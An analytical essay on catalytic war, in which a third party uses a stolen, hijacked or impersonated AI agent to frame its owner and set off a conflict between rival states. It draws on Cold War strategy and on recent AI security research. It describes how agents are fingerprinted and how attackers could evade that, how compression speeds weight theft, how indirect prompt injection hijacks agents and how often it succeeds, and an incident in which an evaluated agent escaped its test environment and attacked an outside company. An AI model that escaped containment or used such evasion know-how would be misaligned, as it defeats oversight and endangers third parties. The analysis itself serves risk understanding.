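# Catalytic war and false-flag attacks using captured or impersonated AI agents

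## What catalytic war is, and how AI agents could be used to start one

Catalytic war is a war between two powers that a third party deliberately sets off. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst starts a reaction between other substances and is itself unchanged. During the Cold War, the worry was that a small or new nuclear power would push the United States and the Soviet Union into a nuclear exchange, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point. *A theory of catalytic war*, a paper by Donald Kobe, addressed the idea in 1962. No such war happened. AI agents are AI systems that pursue a task by taking actions through software or machines. They give a third party a new way to try to start a catalytic war, because an attacker may be able to act through someone else's agent or a good imitation of it.

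Suppose two rival states, Norland and Sudland, both use AI agents to guard their own military networks and probe each other's. A third country, Westmark, copies Sudland's agent. Months later, it runs the copy on its own machines to break into the control systems of Norland's power grid and cut power to four cities in winter. People die in hospitals. The intruder's software, working habits and login credentials all match an agent that Norland's analysts have watched for years and know to be Sudland's. After a day's deliberation, Norland's government accepts what the evidence seems to show and destroys a military data centre in Sudland. Westmark does not reveal its role, and Sudland, which did not order the grid attack, sees the strike as unprovoked and retaliates.

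Westmark is the catalyst, the party that carries out or stages the attack. Sudland is the owner of the agent and the party the catalyst wants blamed. An owner can also be a company or, more speculatively, an AI system. Norland is the victim, which has to decide whom to blame and whether to hit back.

Westmark used a seized copy, which is the owner's own agent running on machines that the catalyst controls. It could instead have used a hijacked agent, which still runs on the owner's systems but follows the catalyst's instructions, or an impersonated agent, which is a different system that the catalyst passes off as the owner's. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists a narrow version of impersonation among its threats, in which an adversary poses as a registered agent by presenting credentials it does not control. One route can also lead to another. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that attackers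 may hijack the agents AI companies use internally in order to steal the companies' models and code. An attacker who succeeded would have used a hijacked agent to obtain a seized copy.

An attack by an AI agent does not always implicate the agent's maker, though. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* recounts how, by Anthropic's assessment in November 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and used it against roughly thirty targets worldwide. The agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic disclosed the campaign itself, and the blame fell on the group that directed the agent. An agent that anyone can rent is poorly suited to framing its maker, so a catalyst needs one that the victim associates with a single owner.

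Hardly anyone has written about this exact scenario. The Modern War Institute essay comes closest, but its fictional cases involve manipulated data, floods of social media posts and deepfake video, not stolen agents. There is evidence about parts of the scenario: Cold War thinking on why states strike in haste, the record of hackers who posed as other hackers, formal models of retaliation under uncertainty, laboratory work on imitating and tracing agents, and a few real incidents from 2025 and 2026. The danger has to be judged from this evidence, because nobody has tested the whole scenario.

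### What has to go right for the catalyst

For the plan to work, the catalyst must obtain the owner's identity in a usable form, do serious harm with it and stay hidden. The victim must then blame the owner in particular and retaliate before anyone finds the error.

Obtaining the identity looks at least partly feasible. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe agents as vulnerable extensions of the people and organisations they act for. They add that the difficulty of authenticating agents can help false-flag attacks, in which an attacker arranges for someone else to take the blame. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, had AI agents imitate five known state hacking groups from Russia, China and North Korea. In the runs where the agents broke in, 55 to 80 per cent of the techniques they used matched the imitated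 group's published profile. Because those profiles are public, a match does not show that the agents could fool an intelligence service with private records.

Serious harm is hard to cause, because an AI agent that can find software flaws may still fail to bring down a defended target. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Anthropic restricted access to its model Mythos Preview because it could, by itself, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. But in the Balassone experiments, where AI agents defended both networks, the attacking agents failed in all ten attempts to compromise a military network, though they compromised an ordinary company network in all ten. The attackers used Claude Opus 4.6, and stronger models have come out since, so the military result may not last. Still, states tend to put their best defenses around the targets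 whose loss might provoke a war.

Staying hidden matters to the catalyst both before and after the attack. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that an aggressor is deterred only if it thinks it might get caught. Nobody could expect to get away with a nuclear attack on a country that has launch-detection satellites and nuclear forensics, but the worry is that AI removes this certainty for other kinds of attack. The plan works if the disguise holds until the victim has retaliated. A catalyst that cares about its own survival needs it to hold much longer, since exposure would leave it facing two injured powers.

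Even a perfectly hidden catalyst can fail at the next step, because the victim may conclude that it does not know who attacked it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is likely when an agent runs on a vendor's model. The victim sees the harmful actions, the accounts and the network traffic, but the vendor holds the records that tie the agent to a customer. This gap helps hide the catalyst, but it also gives a cautious victim good reason to doubt a convenient answer about who was responsible. The Modern War Institute essay argues, however, that leaders in a crisis will tend to assume the worst of their rival and check less rigorously.

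It also gives a small real example. In 2016 a news site falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was fictitious. The minister had publicly blamed Israel because of a fabrication that took almost no technical skill, and nothing further happened because the correction came before anyone had done more than post online.

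The last condition, that the victim retaliates before the error is discovered, is probably where most attempts would fail today. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) points out that a country can wait for better evidence if it loses nothing by striking an hour later, but is under great pressure to act on what it has if it fears losing its forces in that hour. A separate literature addresses how sure a victim should be before it strikes, known as its retaliation threshold. Just Security observes that decades of hacking between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation, partly because the human operators in charge could pause or call off operations.

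The chance of success is a product of conditional probabilities. Write I for obtaining the identity, H for serious harm, S for staying hidden, B for the victim blaming the owner, and R for retaliation before the error comes out. Then

P(success) = P(I) × P(H | I) × P(S | I, H) × P(B | I, H, S) × P(R | I, H, S, B)

where the bar means "given that". With invented numbers, say 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the product is 0.006, or about one chance in 170, although no single step but the last looks especially unlikely. Now put the same attack in the middle of a crisis and suppose that the last two numbers rise to 0.8 and 0.4. The product becomes 0.038, more than six times as high, and the catalyst has become no more skilful. It has only picked its moment.

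These figures only illustrate the arithmetic. Goldstein and Miller's *Accidental War* argued during the Cold War that nobody could quantify the human errors and misunderstandings that might start a war, and the objection applies at least as strongly here. The "given that" conditions matter more than the values because the steps affect one another. A service skilled enough to steal an agent is probably also good at hiding, so success at one step makes success at the other more likely. A more harmful attack makes retaliation more tempting, but it also draws more investigators and gives them more evidence to examine.

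The formula also stops at the victim's strike, which leads to war only if the owner strikes back. It may well do so, since it knows it did nothing and has good reason to see the strike as aggression. But the owner also has a reason, which the victim lacked, to find out quickly what the victim thinks it did.

### Neighbouring kinds of war

In an accidental war, nobody intends the event that starts it, which can be a radar fault or a misread order. Schelling disliked the phrase "accidental war" because "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war," and he listed a third party's mischief alongside accidents and false alarms as things that might trigger a bad decision. In his view, the remedies are largely the same, since whatever gives leaders time to check protects them against mischief as well as faulty sensors. But a third party trying to start a war can also choose the most dangerous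 time to act.

AI agents have already produced accidents of this sort. In 2026 an OpenAI agent under evaluation escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its evaluation. According to Chocron and colleagues, the source became clear only when the two investigations converged. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes another case, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, working on a hacking exercise, found instructions to install a software package that did not exist. A package of that name then went live on the real internet for about an hour and ran on fifteen computers whose owners had no connection to the test.

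If the Hugging Face case had occurred between two governments, a victim that blamed the agent's owner would have identified the right party but misread its motive. In a catalytic attack using a seized copy or an impersonated agent, a victim that blamed the owner would have the wrong party, which is misidentification in the strict sense. A hijacked agent is an intermediate case, because the attack does come from the owner's machines and an honest owner that checks its logs will find it there.

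Proxy war can look like catalytic war because both involve a third party, but a proxy works for one of the rivals. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that criminal hackers often shelter in countries that protect them from their foreign victims, and that the host government may direct or influence what they do. A victim that blames the sponsor for such an attack is right, or nearly right. But a catalyst can pose as either the owner or the owner's proxy, and a loose relationship is easier to fake than a chain of command.

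An owner may also attack under a false name. If Sudland itself had blacked out the four cities while pretending to be a criminal gang, it would have been trying to do damage and avoid a war. In a nastier variant, an owner attacks with its own agent and then claims that someone stole it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* lists this kind of denial among its threats, describing a human owner who does not claim responsibility for what an agent did. The excuse becomes more believable as agent theft becomes more plausible, and an innocent owner whose agent really was stolen has to give the same explanation as a guilty one.

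Finally, a state that already wants a war may stage an attack on itself, or seize on a doubtful one, as a pretext. It uses the evidence to persuade others and was never deceived itself, so better attribution would not stop the war. In a catalytic war, the victim would have held back had it known the truth, so tracing the attack can prevent the war.

### Two settings

Today, people run the agents and people decide whether to retaliate. An agent's owner is a government or company whose officials can call the victim. The victim's decision goes through analysts and ministers and usually takes days or longer, which leaves time for the error to surface. Chocron and colleagues think existing methods of investigation are good enough for individual incidents, but that the number of incidents is a problem because each needs its own slow inquiry across several organisations. This both hinders and helps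 a catalyst, because a government will give its full attention to one spectacular attack unless it comes amid a hundred others.

In this hypothetical setting, the rivals are themselves AI systems, and their forces are made of many copies. Hammond and colleagues call ease of duplication a fundamental fact about AI software, one that allows the cost of training a system to be spread over millions of instances. An owner with a million copies in the field might not notice that one had been seized. The seized copy would behave like the rest of the owner's forces because it is the same software, so even a victim who studied its conduct carefully might find nothing unusual.

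This setting's effect on the last condition is less clear. With no cabinet to convene, an AI victim could strike within seconds, but it could also search logs and question the owner just as quickly, and an AI owner could answer as fast. The catalyst gains little if checking speeds up as much as striking, but gains a lot if striking speeds up while proof of who was behind the attack still depends on records that another party is slow to release. There are no incidents to learn from here, only theory and experiments with present-day models. The change from one setting to the other can also be gradual. A government that lets its agents answer intrusions automatically has moved part of the way, even if its ministers believe they still make the decisions.

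## The Cold War fear of a war started by a third country

The strategists who first wrote about catalytic war were thinking of bombers and missiles, and many of their colleagues found the idea far-fetched. Some of the doubts were based on the physics of nuclear weapons, but others were based on how a government behaves when it has time to think, and those may also apply to AI agents.

### Kahn, Kobe and Rowen

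Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist who co-founded the Hudson Institute, returned to the subject several times. In his essay for Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), he listed five ways a nuclear war could start: by accident, through a game of chicken in which neither side backs down, by deliberate calculation, by escalation from a smaller fight, and by the act of a third nation (catalytic war). He ordered them roughly from most to least likely, so catalytic war came last. He thought even accidental war improbable, and said it would be hard to convince him that the chance was above one in ten a year. But he also thought one in a hundred would be too high a risk. At that rate, the chance of at least one war in thirty years is about 26 per cent, so Kahn could rank a danger low and still want governments to plan for it.

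In *Some Problems in the Near Future*, Kahn (1962) expected nuclear weapons to spread, and he thought this would let many nations worsen a crisis or start a war between two other powers "for purposes of their own". He asked how a country should react if missiles from submarines destroyed two of its cities and it could not tell which of several nations had fired them. He left the question open, but pointed out that if one nation was the obvious suspect, a third power could attack with less danger to itself. On this view, a catalyst might not need a disguise, because the victim might blame the nation it already suspected for an anonymous attack.

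Kahn also used "catalytic war" more loosely. Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, summarises his 1962 definition as a war started by a third party, "as in World War I". That example does not fit a false flag well. In 1914 an assassin killed the heir to the Austrian throne, Austria blamed Serbia, and alliances and mobilisation plans drew in the great powers. Neither Germany nor Russia mistook the other for the assassin. The term therefore covers two mechanisms: a third party openly draws others into its quarrel because they have promised to help or have interests at stake, or the victim is wrong about who attacked it. Only the second has much to do with stolen or imitated AI agents.

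Also in 1962, Kobe gave the subject an eighteen-page article of its own in *The Journal of Conflict Resolution*.

By the 1980s the emphasis had moved towards the superpowers being openly drawn into other countries' conflicts. Henry Rowen wrote about catalytic war in *Hawks, Doves, and Owls* (1985), a Harvard study of how to avoid nuclear war. According to The New York Review of Books, he considered that such a war might start through a dispute involving a third country in which the superpowers backed opposite sides, or through the activities of a terrorist organisation. He thought neither was very likely, and that the superpowers had a clear common interest in staying out of a war.

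The two patrons' common interest in avoiding war is a good reason to doubt that a quarrel between their clients would draw them in, because each patron can see what is happening and hold back. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a disguised attack would do so, because a victim that has just lost a city and blames its rival will also believe that the rival no longer cares about their common interest.

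### Who might want such a war

Kahn divided possible catalysts into "ambitious" and "desperate" nations. An ambitious nation might hope to rise once the leading powers had ruined each other, while a desperate one might be losing a war of its own and see no other way out. Kahn worried about countries that would grow rich enough to afford advanced weapons while remaining hostile to the existing order. Wohlstetter comments that Kahn had China in mind.

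In April 1970, during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in Vienna, the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov asked for measures against a war started through "provocative attack by a third party". A week later, Smith (1970), in *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation*, told President Nixon that the American side was about to present its own views on the matter. Semenov's phrase named no country, but the Office of the Historian, which publishes the State Department's records, lists "provocative attacks" under China in its index to the SALT papers. According to the Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*, Nixon wrote "very significant! China" beside a sentence in which his adviser Henry Kissinger reported that the Soviets would accept a limited deal allowing missile defences against third countries. These exchanges show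 that both superpowers took the possibility seriously enough to raise it at the highest level, though they are not evidence that China planned anything.

An ally that doubts its protector's promises might also try to start a war that the protector would be forced to join. Some strategists in the 1960s described France's small nuclear force as a trigger of this kind, since a French strike on the Soviet Union might have drawn in the United States against its will. France would have made such a strike openly. An ally using deception would have to attack its own protector in the rival's name, and if the truth came out, it would lose the protection it was trying to secure.

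The political scientist Vipin Narang uses a similar term, "catalytic posture", for a different idea. A state with a small or half-hidden arsenal signals that it may reveal or use its weapons unless a powerful patron, usually the United States, steps in to help. His examples are Israel, South Africa and Pakistan during parts of their nuclear histories. Such a state usually wants diplomatic pressure or supplies, and it needs the patron to know exactly who is making the threat. Anyone who plans to start a war by framing somebody else has to stay hidden, because the plan fails as soon as the victim learns who is behind it.

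Kahn came closer to describing modern impersonation in a passage about large powers bullying small ones. Once a small country has nuclear missiles, he argued, a large one could "counterfeit" a launch and blame it on the small country to justify disarming it by force. He expected many onlookers to applaud. The fake launch would be a pretext rather than a catalytic war, but it would work much like a false-flag attack with a copied agent, and it depends on the small country having something worth imitating.

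Novelists worked out how a misidentified attacker could lead to war before analysts did. Schelling retold the plot of Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, in which Albania bombs Naples, somebody unknown bombs Tel Aviv, and Britain and America make threatening gestures at Cairo. Egypt then bombs Washington, and the Americans retaliate against Russia because an official with only minutes to decide makes the wrong choice. Schelling found the story sketchy and complained that it was easy to imagine accidents but much harder to trace how one would lead to war.

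### Why many thought it would not work

Johnson (2021) has revived the idea for the present day in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, and notes that many people considered the Cold War version unworkable. Some of their reasons have held up better than others.

In 1960 only four states had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. A victim could therefore consider every country that might be the catalyst. Kahn's fear depended on more countries getting the weapons. According to Wohlstetter's compendium, in 1965 he imagined a sudden spread to fifty or sixty inexperienced countries in the 1980s or 1990s, and nothing like that happened. But having few suspects helps the catalyst in one way, because if one of them is a sworn enemy with thousands of warheads, the victim will suspect that enemy first.

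A missile can also be traced to its launch site. Radar can follow its path and work backwards, and in 1960 Schelling was already writing about satellites that would detect a missile's burning engine. For a missile fired from a country's own territory, this objection is close to decisive. Kahn chose submarines for his example because tracing their missiles leads only to a patch of ocean that the submarine has since left. A bomb in a suitcase has no flight path to trace. Investigators can compare its radioactive debris with what they know of other countries' bomb material, but that takes time and good reference samples. The objection was therefore much weaker against the weapons Kahn worried about than against those most countries could build.

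Another difficulty for the catalyst was that one explosion does not look like a nuclear war. Kahn's own arithmetic about a surprise attack on American bombers shows how large the real thing would have to be. He gave the Soviets 300 missiles against fifty air bases, aimed six at each base and assumed that half of them would work. The chance that a given base survives is then

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64

and the chance that all fifty are destroyed is

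(63/64)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.46

A country with one missile could destroy only one of its victim's fifty bases. The attack would kill a great many people, but leaders hurry when their ability to hit back is threatened, and this attack would not threaten it. Kahn thought it very unlikely that an attack by a single aircraft would start a war.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, a single bomb on a capital could damage the victim's ability to respond far more than a bomb on an airfield. Hermann writes in *Crisis Stability in Soviet-American Strategic Relations* that by the early 1980s people had come to see how vulnerable military command systems were to a small nuclear attack, or even to sabotage and jamming. Kahn himself described the second weakness. After an ambiguous warning, a careful commander takes some precaution, such as sending bombers into the air. The other side suspects an attack and takes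 its own precautions, which seem to confirm the original warning. Each step is defensive, but the two sides may still pass the point of no return. The Soviet diplomat Arkady Sobolev made the same complaint at the United Nations in 1958, when he asked what would happen if both air fleets took off over false alarms and met over the Arctic. A catalyst would not have to imitate a full attack if it could start this cycle with a small one.

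The risk of discovery should also have put most states off. Let w be the chance that the attack leads to the war the catalyst wants, G what that war is worth to it, d the chance that the victim or its rival finds out who did it, and L what the catalyst then loses. Leaving aside the cost of the attack itself, it makes sense only if

wG > dL

If w were 0.02 and d were 0.5, which are invented values, the war would have to be worth more than twenty-five times what the catalyst stands to lose, L. A small country facing an angry nuclear power could lose nearly everything it has, and no plausible gain is twenty-five times that. The gain is also doubtful, because a neighbour of two countries at nuclear war would get fallout and might be hit by some of the missiles. But the argument is much weaker for Kahn's desperate nation. A government that expects to be overrun within a month has little left to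 lose, so L is small and even a poor chance may look worth taking. The same is true of a private group with no territory to bomb.

The last reason, and the one Schelling cared about most, is that a victim with secure forces can wait. He described two ways a country can make sure it is able to retaliate. It can build warning systems, with radars, satellites and "bomb alarms" that immediately report a nuclear explosion on its soil. Or it can build forces that survive a surprise attack, such as missiles in hardened silos or on submarines, and bombers that are always in the air. Warning gives a leader only a few minutes to choose between firing, which risks responding to a false alarm, and waiting, which risks losing the weapons to a real attack. A leader with survivable forces doesn't have to make that choice. Such forces also give the other side less reason to panic, because it knows its rival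 has no need to.

Official American policy, at least as negotiators described it, favoured waiting over launching on warning alone. During the 1970 talks the United States told the Soviets it was highly desirable for neither side to feel compelled to launch its missiles on warning alone, according to records at the National Security Archive. Another document there shows that Smith quoted Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, who had called launching on warning "a very dangerous strategy". Smith said he would welcome a similar statement from Moscow.

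It is less clear how far the forces themselves allowed for patience. Stephen Meyer, a contributor to the same Harvard study as Rowen, found that the Soviet Union kept no strategic bombers on alert and only a small part of its submarine missiles ready. He concluded that most of the Soviet military was not set up to go to war at a moment's notice. The journalist Daniel Ford, who visited American command posts, was much more pessimistic. One expert told him that the command system was so vulnerable to an opponent's first move that the American nuclear force was "primed to go—massively". The New York Review of Books discussed both accounts and doubted that the Harvard study had looked closely enough at the kind of problems Ford described.

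Hermann adds that calm in peacetime may not last through a crisis. Leaders may discover unknown weaknesses in their own forces. They see the other side's precautions as preparations for attack, and they get tired. If they come to believe that war is inevitable and that their weapons may not survive it, striking first starts to look sensible. Survivable forces therefore protect well against a catalyst that attacks during a calm period, but less reliably if it waits for a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis.

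By 1965 Kahn was fairly hopeful on this point. He expected nuclear powers to be "extraordinarily cautious" after a nuclear exchange, and not to hit back blindly, if they had reliable control over their forces and understood the idea of a measured response. This prediction has never been tested. No government or group is known to have tried to start a nuclear war between the superpowers by deception, so the absence of such a war is very weak evidence that a victim would not have been fooled.

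### What Washington and Moscow agreed to do

Schelling suggested in 1960 that after an accident or a third party's mischief, the two governments would need some way to assure each other that neither was treating the incident as the start of a war. He also foresaw that if both sides had gone on high alert, the first to relax would be exposed, so they would need an agreed timetable for standing down and perhaps observers to confirm it. The agreements that followed dealt at length with communication but included almost nothing on how to stand down.

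The first safeguard was the hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up under a memorandum signed on 20 June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Each government had to establish its end of the link for use in emergencies, keep it working at all times and get incoming messages promptly to its head of government. Neither was required to send messages or believe them. The link proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War. President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going only to investigate. A third country had attacked a superpower during a war in which the superpowers backed opposite sides, and Johnson's message addressed the cycle of alarm and counter-alarm that Kahn had described.

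In 1970 the Soviets seemed to want something more ambitious. Smith's report of Semenov's remarks mentions only one concrete proposal, to limit where missile submarines could patrol. This would have partly solved Kahn's puzzle about anonymous submarines, since a missile launched from waters that both superpowers had promised to avoid would suggest that another country had fired it. It would also have kept American submarines away from Soviet shores, which may have been the main attraction. The Americans were wary of doing too much together. On instructions, their delegation rewrote a draft statement so that it would not seem to suggest joint systems for dealing with accidental or unauthorised launches.

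The agreement they signed on 30 September 1971 was more modest. Each side promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its own nuclear weapons, and to improve them as it saw fit. Each had to notify the other at once of any accidental, unauthorised "or any other unexplained" incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could lead to war. The same applied if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference. Each also had to give advance notice of missile tests that would fly beyond its territory towards the other. In any other unexplained nuclear incident, each promised to act so that the other was less likely to misread its actions.

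The word "unexplained" in the 1971 text is the main safeguard against a catalyst, because it means a government must contact the rival it suspects after a nuclear explosion it cannot account for. But the text does not require the victim to hold its fire while the two sides talk. The two governments reportedly reached a further understanding in 1985 about nuclear incidents caused by third parties, including terrorists.

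The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, signed on 22 June 1973, was broader and vaguer. The two countries promised to avoid military confrontations and to refrain from threatening or using force where that might endanger peace. If relations between them, or between other countries, seemed to carry a risk of nuclear war, they had to consult urgently and try to avert it. The wording fits catalytic war very well because it covers quarrels that begin elsewhere, but the agreement had little effect. It left the right of self-defence and all existing alliance commitments untouched, and Kissinger, who had negotiated it, later called it only "marginally useful".

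The last of these measures began in 1982, when three American senators, Sam Nunn, John Warner and Henry Jackson, called for a joint American-Soviet centre for controlling crises. The agreement that the two foreign ministers signed in September 1987 instead created two separate nuclear risk reduction centres, one in Washington and one in Moscow, and Hermann calls it "a pale version" of the original idea. Each government had to staff its own centre and use it to send routine notices, mainly of missile launches, while the hotline remained the channel for crises. The centres could help a little with misidentification, since an unannounced launch stands out more when both sides usually announce theirs.

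All four measures gave the victim someone to ask about an attack but no way to check the answer, and a guilty rival would deny responsibility as firmly as an innocent one. This was less of a problem with nuclear weapons, because the victim could also compare the denial with its own radar tracks and debris samples.

### Which doubts depend on the bomb

The argument from scarcity depends almost entirely on physics. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes large, conspicuous plants. An AI agent is a set of files. It may be hard to steal, and running it takes expensive chips, but a catalyst that has the files can copy them for almost nothing.

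Tracing a missile or bomb also depends on physics, because a missile has to be launched from somewhere and a bomb leaves debris whose composition reflects how it was made. An intruding program, however, can arrive through a chain of rented or hacked machines in countries that have nothing to do with the attack, and the traces it leaves are data, which an attacker can forge. The argument that one explosion does not look like a war also weakens, because a single stolen agent can run many copies and attack many targets on the same night.

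The deterrent effect of discovery carries over only partly to attacks using AI agents. L in the inequality is as large as before, but d, the chance of being caught, depended largely on radar and debris.

Schelling's argument about waiting applies whatever the attacker uses, as long as the victim can still retaliate afterwards. A country whose missile submarines are safe at sea can spend a week finding out who blacked out four of its cities and still retaliate just as hard. It loses that freedom if the attacker has got into the systems that command those submarines, or if its leaders merely fear that this has happened.

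## How an attacker can act under another AI agent's name

A false flag works only if the victim recognises the agent that attacked it, or thinks it does. In the opening example, Norland's analysts recognised Sudland's agent by its software, habits and logins. An agent may be recognisable by its model weights, its signing keys and accounts, its network location, its memory and instructions, and its style of behaviour. A thief can copy most of these, but the owner can cancel only a few.

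### The marks of an agent's identity

Model weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds to what it reads. A thief can copy them exactly, and the owner cannot disable the copy. But the victim of an attack rarely sees the agent's weights. Unless it captures a machine the agent was running on, it has to infer which model the agent used from how the agent behaved.

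A signing key is a secret number that an agent uses to mark its messages so that others can check who sent them. Passwords and access tokens are cruder, since a service admits whoever presents the right string of characters. All of these take only a moment to copy, and the copy works as well as the original. They are also the easiest proofs of identity to cancel, because the owner can tell everyone to reject the old one and issue a replacement. That stops further misuse but doesn't undo what the thief has already signed.

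An agent's network location is the set of addresses and data centres it works from. A catalyst can't copy an address like a file, so it has to get into one of the owner's machines and work from there, and the owner can then cut that machine off. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which discusses how to detect AI agents that have escaped human control, argues that investigators can at first trace such an agent to the lab that built it, but that this gets harder once the agent has its own infrastructure. A stolen agent running on the catalyst's machines lacks that link from the start, which hides the catalyst but also removes one reason to blame the owner.

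The agent's memory is the record it keeps between tasks, and its instructions are the standing orders its owner has written. A catalyst can copy both if it gains access to where the owner stores them. They may contain details that no outsider would know, such as a list of past targets, so traces of them in an attack could be very persuasive evidence that the owner's agent carried it out. The owner can change its own copy but not the stolen one, which slowly goes out of date.

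A victim mostly sees an agent's style, which is a surprisingly good guide to the model it runs on. Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, asked 25 models multiple-choice questions with no right answer. When asked for a colour of the rainbow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Flash picked red in all twenty trials, while GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 picked blue every time. Ten such questions identified the model with 99 per cent accuracy. But Yan and colleagues had recorded each model's preferences beforehand, and Norland can't buy access to Sudland's military agent to do the same. It would have to rely on records of earlier intrusions.

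An agent's style depends on its harness, the software that turns the model's decisions into actions, as well as on the model's weights. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tracked the clicks and timing of agents running on 14 models as they used Wikipedia and Amazon. Their classifier recognised the easiest model with an F1 score of 96 per cent, a measure that penalises both missed and false identifications. When they changed the harness, recognition fell almost to chance. It recovered to between 74 and 81 per cent when they trained the classifier on both harnesses. A catalyst that steals the weights and writes its own harness may therefore end up with an agent that Norland's analysts don't recognise.

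Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested whether their classifier could detect that an agent was new to it. For most models, it did only somewhat better than chance. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when the training data included it, but when the researchers left it out, the classifier did worse than chance at flagging it as unknown on three of the four sets of tasks. Analysts whose methods have the same weakness may attribute an unfamiliar agent's attack to the most similar agent they have on file, which would help an impostor. However, shopping on Amazon is very different from breaking into a power grid, and intelligence services have other evidence to work with.

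An owner can't cancel its agent's style, but it can change it. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of ways to identify models, lists several things that disturb a behavioural fingerprint, including different system prompts (the model's standing instructions), randomness in the model's answers, filters and gradual changes to the model. Each update by Sudland could make last year's copy look a little less like Sudland's current agent.

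### Seized copies

To run a seized copy, the catalyst needs the weights, the harness and enough specialised chips. Getting the weights out is probably the hardest part, because they are large and their owner guards them. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, consider an adversary that tries to sneak them out of a data centre, and argue that compression makes the theft easier. If S is the size of the files, r the rate at which data can leave without attracting attention, and c the factor by which the thief compresses the files, the transfer takes

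t = S / (c × r)

Suppose, to use invented figures, that the model takes up one terabyte and the thief sends only one megabyte a second to avoid detection. The transfer would take about eleven and a half days. Compressing the model tenfold would cut that to about 28 hours, leaving the owner a tenth of the time to notice the theft.

Once an attacker has a model's weights, running the model is fairly ordinary work. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American government's AI testing institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows this with a Chinese model whose weights anyone may download. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers and reproduced two of the developer's test results, even though it used a version that stores the weights at lower precision. It did have the developer's recommended settings, which a thief might have to work out independently. CAISI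 also warned that Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially in tests of security and safeguards. So a model can keep its abilities on someone else's machines and still behave differently in ways that an analyst might notice.

A catalyst that seizes a copy of an agent gets the owner's weights, and most of the owner's style if it takes the harness too. Unless the catalyst steals more than that, the copy has no valid keys, no access to the owner's network and no current memory. The owner might notice the theft while the catalyst is copying the files out. After that, the owner may notice nothing, because its original agent still works and the copy's attacks don't appear in its logs. It could first learn of the theft when Norland accuses it.

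A plan to attack with a stolen copy of a model fails if the owner discovers the theft and warns its rival beforehand. It can also fail if the copy is so old or altered that the victim doesn't connect it with the owner. A commercial model may refuse to carry out an attack. CAISI notes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, and a thief with stolen weights is in much the same position. But retraining the model to stop it refusing might also change the habits the catalyst wanted to preserve.

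There seems to be no public confirmation that anyone stole the weights of a leading closed model in 2025 or 2026, but there are confirmed or reported cases of people using models without permission. According to techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, a group got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos model by guessing its online location. The group used information from a breach at Mercor, an AI training data company, and one member's access as a contractor. This is closer to hijacking than to seizure, since the model stayed where it was and Anthropic could still shut the intruders out. Such access would help a catalyst rehearse an attack, but it would be much less useful for an attack that has to keep running after the owner becomes suspicious.

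### Hijacked agents

A hijacked agent carries nearly every mark that identifies its owner. It runs on the owner's weights, connects from the owner's machines, and uses the owner's keys and stored memory. The catalyst needs only a way to influence what the agent does, and may not have to break into the owner's systems. The usual method is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions into an email, file or web page that the agent will read. This works because current agents combine trusted instructions and outside data in a single input with no clear line between them, as CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes. An agent that probes foreign networks is exposed to this attack because it constantly reads text written by strangers.

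In January 2025 CAISI published tests on agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models that best resisted such attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then designed attacks for that model, the best of which succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The tasks CAISI added included running a program from an untrusted address, which could enable an ordinary cyberattack.

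CAISI also tried five malicious tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57 per cent on a single attempt to 80 per cent over repeated attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one of the 25 attempts at each task would almost certainly have succeeded. The 80 per cent rate suggests that some tasks remained hard however often the testers tried.

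A later competition showed that models have improved a good deal since then. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. About 3 per cent of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also hid what it had done. In one scenario, attackers tried to make the agent mark an email about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary it gave its user.

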